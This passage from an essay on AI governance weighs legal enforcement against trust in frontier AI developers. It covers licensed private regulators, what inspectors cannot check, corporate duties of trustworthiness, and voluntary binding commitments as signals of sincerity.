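Ball's argument counts against lawmakers writing technical tests, but it doesn't show that developers should write their own. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private bodies, which would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. The bodies might also compete to be lenient, since that would attract more customers, so the government would have to be willing to take licences away. Some useful rules hardly depend on the technology. For example, a law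 requiring developers to give six months' notice before weakening a safeguard wouldn't go out of date when the tests did.

### Does enforcement leave room for trust?

A trustworthy developer tests its models for reasons other than fear of a fine, so a strict law might seem to replace trust with mere reliance. That matters little when inspectors can check what a company does and the penalty is large enough to deter violations.

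Inspectors can't check everything, though. They can confirm that a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities, but it is much harder to tell whether its staff tried their best to bring those abilities out. They can read the minutes of a safety meeting without learning which engineer decided not to speak up. The law can secure a minimum standard, but people will still have to trust the company on what inspectors can't check.

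Kirby, Kirton and Crean (2018) argue in *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?* that rebuilding trust in companies takes both regulation and better values inside them. They deny that companies have a general duty to be trustworthy, because in a fair market customers can decide whether a more trustworthy supplier is worth the extra cost. One exception is when people have no choice, and they argue that the state then has good reason to step in. This exception surely applies to the dangers of frontier AI, since someone who has never used a chatbot could still catch a virus that one helped to design.

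Jones's point about conflicts of interest suggests another reply. If a law requires every developer to spend 60 days testing, a manager who wants to test properly because people are counting on her no longer has to explain to her colleagues why a rival should get a two-month lead. A manager at another company may test only because she is afraid of breaking the law.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell these two managers apart, because both companies now test for 60 days. A law that makes everyone safer in one respect also makes good conduct in that respect weaker evidence of motives. To judge which company to trust with things no inspector can check, outsiders would have to look at what each does beyond the legal minimum.

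Kirby and colleagues count letting someone else enforce a developer's promises as a way for it to demonstrate reliability. For example, a developer could sign a contract that allowed a government tester to block a release until testing was finished. A developer that meant to keep its promise anyway would lose little by signing, and much less than one that expected to break it. The developer might later keep the promise out of fear of the contract, but it would have signed voluntarily.

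Supporting a new law is a weaker signal of the same kind, because the law would also bind the company's rivals. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Amodei has proposed regulations of his own. Olson quotes the technology investor Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei was surely sincere but added that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Outsiders would learn more about Anthropic if it accepted enforceable terms that its rivals had refused.
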